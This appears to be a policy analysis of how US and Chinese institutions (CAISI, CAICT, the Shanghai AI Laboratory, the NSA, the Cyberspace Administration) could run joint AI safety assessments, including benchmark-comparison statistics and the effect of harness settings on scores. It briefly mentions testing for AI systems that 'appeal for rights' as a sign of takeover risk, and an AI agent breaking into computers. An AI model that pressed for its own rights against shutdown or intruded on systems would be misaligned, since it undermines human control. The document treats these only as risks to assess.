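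CAISI's technical reputation has limits too. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies chose not to publish. Still, a Chinese laboratory that wanted to learn how to test safeguards might reasonably approach UK AISI before CAISI.

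### CAISI with a Chinese testing institute

CAISI's most obvious partners for technical work are CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT has stronger connections to policy and industry than the laboratory does, so a method it adopted could spread quickly among Chinese companies.

CAICT's tests are a poorer match. IAPS reports that CAICT's Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and offenses against "public order and morality". One part apparently tests for "appeals for rights" by an AI system, which IAPS connects to CAICT's interest in the risk of AI takeover. A model that asks for rights might still obey an order to stop, so such appeals are only weak evidence of loss of control. CAISI and CAICT would have to spend their first meetings finding a subject they both test.

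The Shanghai laboratory would be easier to work with, because its tests already cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw its work converging with American and British evaluations in the risks covered and the methods used. But the laboratory cannot require Chinese companies to adopt a method, and its main purpose is to advance the Chinese AI industry. American officials would worry that teaching it how to test models would also help it build better ones.

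That worry is the main argument against any technical pairing. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares the problem with Cold War cooperation on permissive action links, a technology for keeping control of nuclear weapons. The United States had an interest in its rival's weapons being secure, and earlier contact between specialists can make such cooperation possible. But with AI, help with safety might also improve Chinese capabilities. RAND suggests it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead.

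This is a good reason to keep unreleased models and elicitation techniques out of a first project. It is a weaker objection to comparing scores from running a published test on a published model, because neither side would reveal much. RAND's history also supports starting small, since specialists who have never met will find it harder to help in a crisis.

BAAI would be the most difficult partner for CAISI because it is on the US Entity List. Other countries are freer to work with it, and Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming. Singapore belongs to the Network, so CAISI could learn about BAAI's methods from Singapore without dealing with BAAI directly.

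### A security agency with a Chinese regulator

The closest counterparts in decisions about releasing or restricting models are probably the NSA, whose director decides which models fall under Trump's June order, and the Cyberspace Administration, which can require assessments before launch. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Chinese government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory are not known to have a comparable role.

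The people in this pairing could act on what they learn, but they would have great difficulty trusting each other. On 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the agencies said this was likely done with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the charge groundless. The NSA would be an odd choice to compare test results with the Chinese state because it is an intelligence agency and had just made this accusation.

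Secrecy would be another drawback. Analysts cited in a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by the Hindustan Times, doubted that the public and other researchers would keep receiving test findings if security agencies gained more control. The agencies' assessments also overlap only partly, because the NSA's new process covers cyber capabilities while most Chinese pre-launch assessments concern content.

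A narrower pairing could avoid some of this. CISA and CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team, could warn each other about an AI agent that had broken into computers in either country without discussing how anyone tests models. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, expects such an intrusion to be a likely trigger for the new incident channel. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He adds that both countries would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could reliably warn each other.

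The officials best placed to make commitments have already met. In New York in September, Bessent discussed AI with He Lifeng, who oversees Chinese economic policy, and announced afterwards that the dialogue was under way. These officials can approve a project and assign people to it, but they would need specialists to tell them whether two test results meant the same thing.

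## What would a joint assessment require of them?

A joint assessment could range from a meeting about methods to a shared test of an unreleased model. The table ranks four forms from easiest to hardest. The last column is a judgment based on the public record as of late November 2026.

| Form | Authority | Staff | Access | Trust | Who could do it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Permission to talk | A few experienced testers | None to models | Low | CAISI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT; CnAISDA could host |
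| Running the same tests separately on an open-weight model | Permission to share results | A small team on each side | Public weights and enough computing power | Moderate | CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Agreeing on thresholds for concern | Power over companies, or a government's word | Testers and senior officials | Comparable test results | High | Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA; the NSA and the Cyberspace Administration come closest |
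| Testing unreleased models together | Consent from companies and both governments | Vetted testers | Private models | Very high | Nobody; CAISI has agreements only with American developers |

### Exchanging methods

The exchange of best practices that Bessent forecast would be the easiest form of joint assessment. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposed starting with tests for extreme risks and with how to organize red teams. He would exclude discussion of how testers prompt a model to disclose sensitive data, and of specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make misuse easier. He also wants American officials to consult the leading developers so that nobody accidentally reveals a company's secrets.

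*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings of technical experts, with no bargaining. Each government would describe its methods and then decide for itself what to change. Topics would include cyberattacks and weapons, but also ordinary failures, such as defective code, that could badly damage critical infrastructure. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) also favors sharing research and data without shared rules. It argues that this would reduce duplicated work and help both countries avoid a disaster that might lead other governments to demand repetitive tests of their own.

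An exchange like this needs suitable delegates from both sides. Singer describes the 2024 Geneva talks as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Asia Society is more critical of the American side and thinks neither delegation had the backing of an institution with both technical skill and authority over frontier models.

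Sending CAISI's testers to meet people from the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT would solve most of this problem. CnAISDA could arrange the meeting. But the testers would need permission from more senior officials, and they would have almost no earlier contact to build on. Asia Society found that, as of June 2026, American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

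### Running the same tests separately

*The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), by the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, recommends starting with open-weight models because checking claims about them takes much less trust. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a serious accident with one could turn the public against all of them. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that meets regularly and might later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models.

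CAISI could do the American half of a joint test, as its assessment of GLM-5.2 shows, and the Shanghai laboratory has the experience to do the Chinese half. Testing one Chinese model and one American model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would make the project look less like a trial of Chinese technology.

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose that each side runs 100 independent tasks on the same model. CAISI records 60 successes and the Chinese laboratory records 50. Even with identical methods, the two totals would rarely match exactly, because each side happened to draw easier or harder tasks and because models do not always give the same answer twice. The standard error of the difference measures how much variation to expect from chance:

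√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = √0.0049 = 0.07

The standard error is therefore about 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they call a gap real. If the two setups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the result does not show a real disagreement.

It does not show agreement either. The 95% range for the true gap runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the American setup might be anywhere from slightly worse to far better at getting the model to succeed. With about 190 tasks on each side, the same percentages would just reach statistical significance.

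Using identical tasks is often a cheaper way to get a clearer answer. Suppose both sides run the same 100 tasks, and the results are as follows:

| | Chinese laboratory: success | Chinese laboratory: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **CAISI: success** | 48 | 12 |
| **CAISI: failure** | 2 | 38 |

The totals are still 60 and 50, but now the testers can compare the results task by task. The two sides agree on 86 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 14, which split 12 to 2. If the setups were equally good, those 14 should split roughly evenly, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The standard error falls to about 3.6 points, so the same 10-point gap is now good evidence of a real difference.

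A hard task is usually hard for both sides, so pairing their results on the same task removes chance differences in which tasks each side gets. Pairing would not help if the two sides' successes were unrelated. The testers would also know which 14 records to read, and might find that one side's software had crashed or that the two sides had scored a partial answer differently. Repeating each task several times would help them separate such causes from the model's randomness.

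A joint assessment could use CTF-Archive, CAISI's public set of hacking puzzles. If a Chinese laboratory ran GLM-5.2 on the puzzles with a margin of error like CAISI's and compared only the overall scores, a gap of up to about 8 points could be due to chance. Comparing results puzzle by puzzle would require CAISI to share its result for each one, but it has published only the overall score.

The two bodies would have to agree on what to test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that rivals test for false or biased content, because this reveals less than testing for cyberattacks. But bias may be the worst place for the US and China to start, since CAISI has scored Chinese models on Communist Party narratives. Public software or hacking tasks would give the two governments less to argue about.

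### Why the settings must match

Adding tasks cannot fix a difference in how the two sides run the model. For example, in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself.

Most of the gap comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two headline scores were also obtained at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before acting.

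| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, the harness alone made a difference of 36 points or more. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the Provider Adapter is better for learning what Astra can do with its maker's own tools, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

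Testers in Washington and Shanghai could easily make a less obvious version of this mistake. CAISI warned that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's online service might give different results from its own tests, especially for safeguards. For SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens per task, which count the model's output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. A Chinese laboratory that allowed 500,000 ordinary tokens would give the model a much smaller budget.

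The two sides would need to agree in writing on the exact model file, harness, prompts, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rules before either saw a result. They would also need a setup that both could run. Lee and Hedlin report that Chinese evaluators lack sufficient computing power, so the two sides might have to agree to test a compressed version of a large model.

### Agreeing on thresholds

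A threshold is a test result above which a government or company should act. The scientists who met in London in April 2026, including Andrew Yao, wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capabilities together. Crossing one would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. According to the statement published by Tsinghua AIR, they wanted a legal compact because they thought voluntary commitments alone would be too weak. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, since a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

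Bucknall and colleagues would probably rank this form of joint assessment as easier than running tests. They class thresholds as "protocols", which mostly record what both sides already know and so carry little risk of leaking secrets. But they warn that protocols are more political than research. The politics matter more for CAISI and CnAISDA, because neither can make a developer act when a model crosses a threshold.

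A threshold also makes small measurement errors matter. If the two governments set it at 55% in the invented example above, CAISI's 60% would trigger action and the Chinese laboratory's 50% would not, although the unpaired results show no real disagreement. The governments would have to agree on what happens when a result falls near the threshold, perhaps a second round of tests with more tasks.

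Lee and Hedlin suggest using Z.ai and Concordia AI's scheme as a template. A "green" model is safe to release in full. The developer of a "yellow" model releases it in stages, limits it to authorized researchers or offers it only through an online service while testers evaluate the weights. The developer of a "red" model suspends its release pending a review. The colors would give officials a common vocabulary, but they could still disagree about which score makes a model red.

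The US could not easily explain where it draws the line on cyber risk, because the benchmark under Trump's June order is classified. According to Asia Society, the government worries that publishing it would reveal too much about its cyber operations. The briefing suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier to address, since neither government wants small groups to acquire such weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The NNSA's test questions would have to stay secret, but the two governments could still discuss what kind of result should worry them.

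A joint assessment may not require a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which each government declared a policy it already favored and negotiated only the announcement's timing and setting. The two governments could announce similar thresholds the same way. Neither could be sure the other would apply its threshold honestly, so they would still need comparable tests.

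### Testing unreleased models together

Nothing in the published terms of CAISI's agreements with American developers suggests that it could share its access to their models with a Chinese tester, and no Chinese institute is known to have similar access to offer in return.

This form of joint assessment is still far off. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to Fable and the more capable Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to American models "politically radioactive", and would keep it off the agenda entirely.

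Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. The technical point is fair, but Asia Society notes that US officials can easily interpret it as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The worry has some basis, since joint testers might copy a private model or tamper with the systems that run it.

A more realistic alternative is for each country to test its own unreleased models and give the other some way to check the results. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on such verification one of the safer areas for rivals to work on. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. For AI, the equivalent would be a tool that confirms a particular claim, such as which model produced a score, and reveals little else. A dishonest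 partner might hide a flaw in the tool that lets it fake compliance, so the paper recommends developing the tool in the open and paying people to find bugs. But methods for checking computer use and audits are still too undeveloped for a joint assessment to rely on now.

### Legal and institutional obstacles

CAISI's duty to assess "adversary" systems gives it a reason to download and test Chinese models but makes cooperation with China awkward. None of its six tasks forbids or instructs it to compare results with a Chinese laboratory. Asia Society calls CAISI indispensable for any serious discussion of evaluations but politically awkward as a formal counterpart, because its expertise is tied to sometimes politicized assessments of Chinese companies. A written instruction from the Commerce Secretary and permission to publish the results would make a joint assessment easier.

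The Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI and export controls. If a joint test found that a Chinese model was unusually good at hacking, American officials could cite the finding to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. A Chinese laboratory would then have helped make the case for restricting its own industry. MacCarthy and Schonander think risk talks should not serve as a way to limit Chinese capabilities. That is a sensible rule, but the Secretary could hardly promise to disregard CAISI's findings when setting export controls.

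BAAI is on the department's Entity List, so sending it controlled software or equipment for a joint test could break the law. The Shanghai laboratory is therefore a simpler partner, though American organizers would have to check whether any participating institution is currently listed.

Published research is the safest material to exchange because US export rules, as generally understood, do not cover information that is already public. Joint papers are also common. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. A project that used only public tests, public weights and published papers would probably face few legal problems. Private test questions, unpublished attack methods and custom software would need legal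 review, especially if a listed institution took part.

Chinese laws on data exports and state secrets could limit what testers send abroad. It is unclear how these laws would apply to test scores or the detailed records that a paired comparison needs. CAICT belongs to a ministry, so its staff may need more approval for foreign contacts than university researchers do. Some contact is clearly possible. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

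Intelligence agencies on both sides may object as well, because even a list of scores can reveal what a government knows how to test.

### Objections and replies

Critics of cooperation worry most that better testing will produce better models. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that asking a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers on tests, and some developers now build the instruction into their systems. A test for a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to develop that skill measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues respond that rivals can avoid sensitive subjects and that early prototypes already let outsiders run a test without seeing its private data.

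But two laboratories cannot match their settings without telling each other which prompts and harnesses they use, and those may be the methods they want to protect. A practical solution is to use a public harness for the joint test and keep their best methods private. UK AISI's free Inspect software would be a natural choice, since CAISI already uses it and the Shanghai laboratory knows it. The scores would then underestimate what the model can do, but they would still be comparable.

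A second worry is that China would demand something in return for taking part, such as access to advanced chips. Singer says the Chinese side went to Geneva hoping to lift export controls, and he rejects any deal that trades chips for safety. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* discusses the same danger for the incident channel and argues that neither government can use an arrangement as leverage if both fear the risks about equally, which is far from certain. The objection is weaker for open-weight testing, because CAISI can test Chinese models without permission and could walk away.

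Either side could also use safety standards against the other. The Wire China article concedes that this would be tempting, and CAISI's mandate on standards gives China reason to be suspicious. Bucknall and colleagues reply that Chinese misuse of standard-setting has been the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. A first project that only reported scores, without deciding what scores a model should get, would give the two sides less to dispute.

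Others think these proposals don't go far enough. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that limits can come only after regular contact has built some trust. They are probably right about what the two governments would accept this year. But in June 2026, Asia Society expected the process to take at least one to two years, and if the scientists who met in London were right, small groups could have some state-level hacking skills before it ends.
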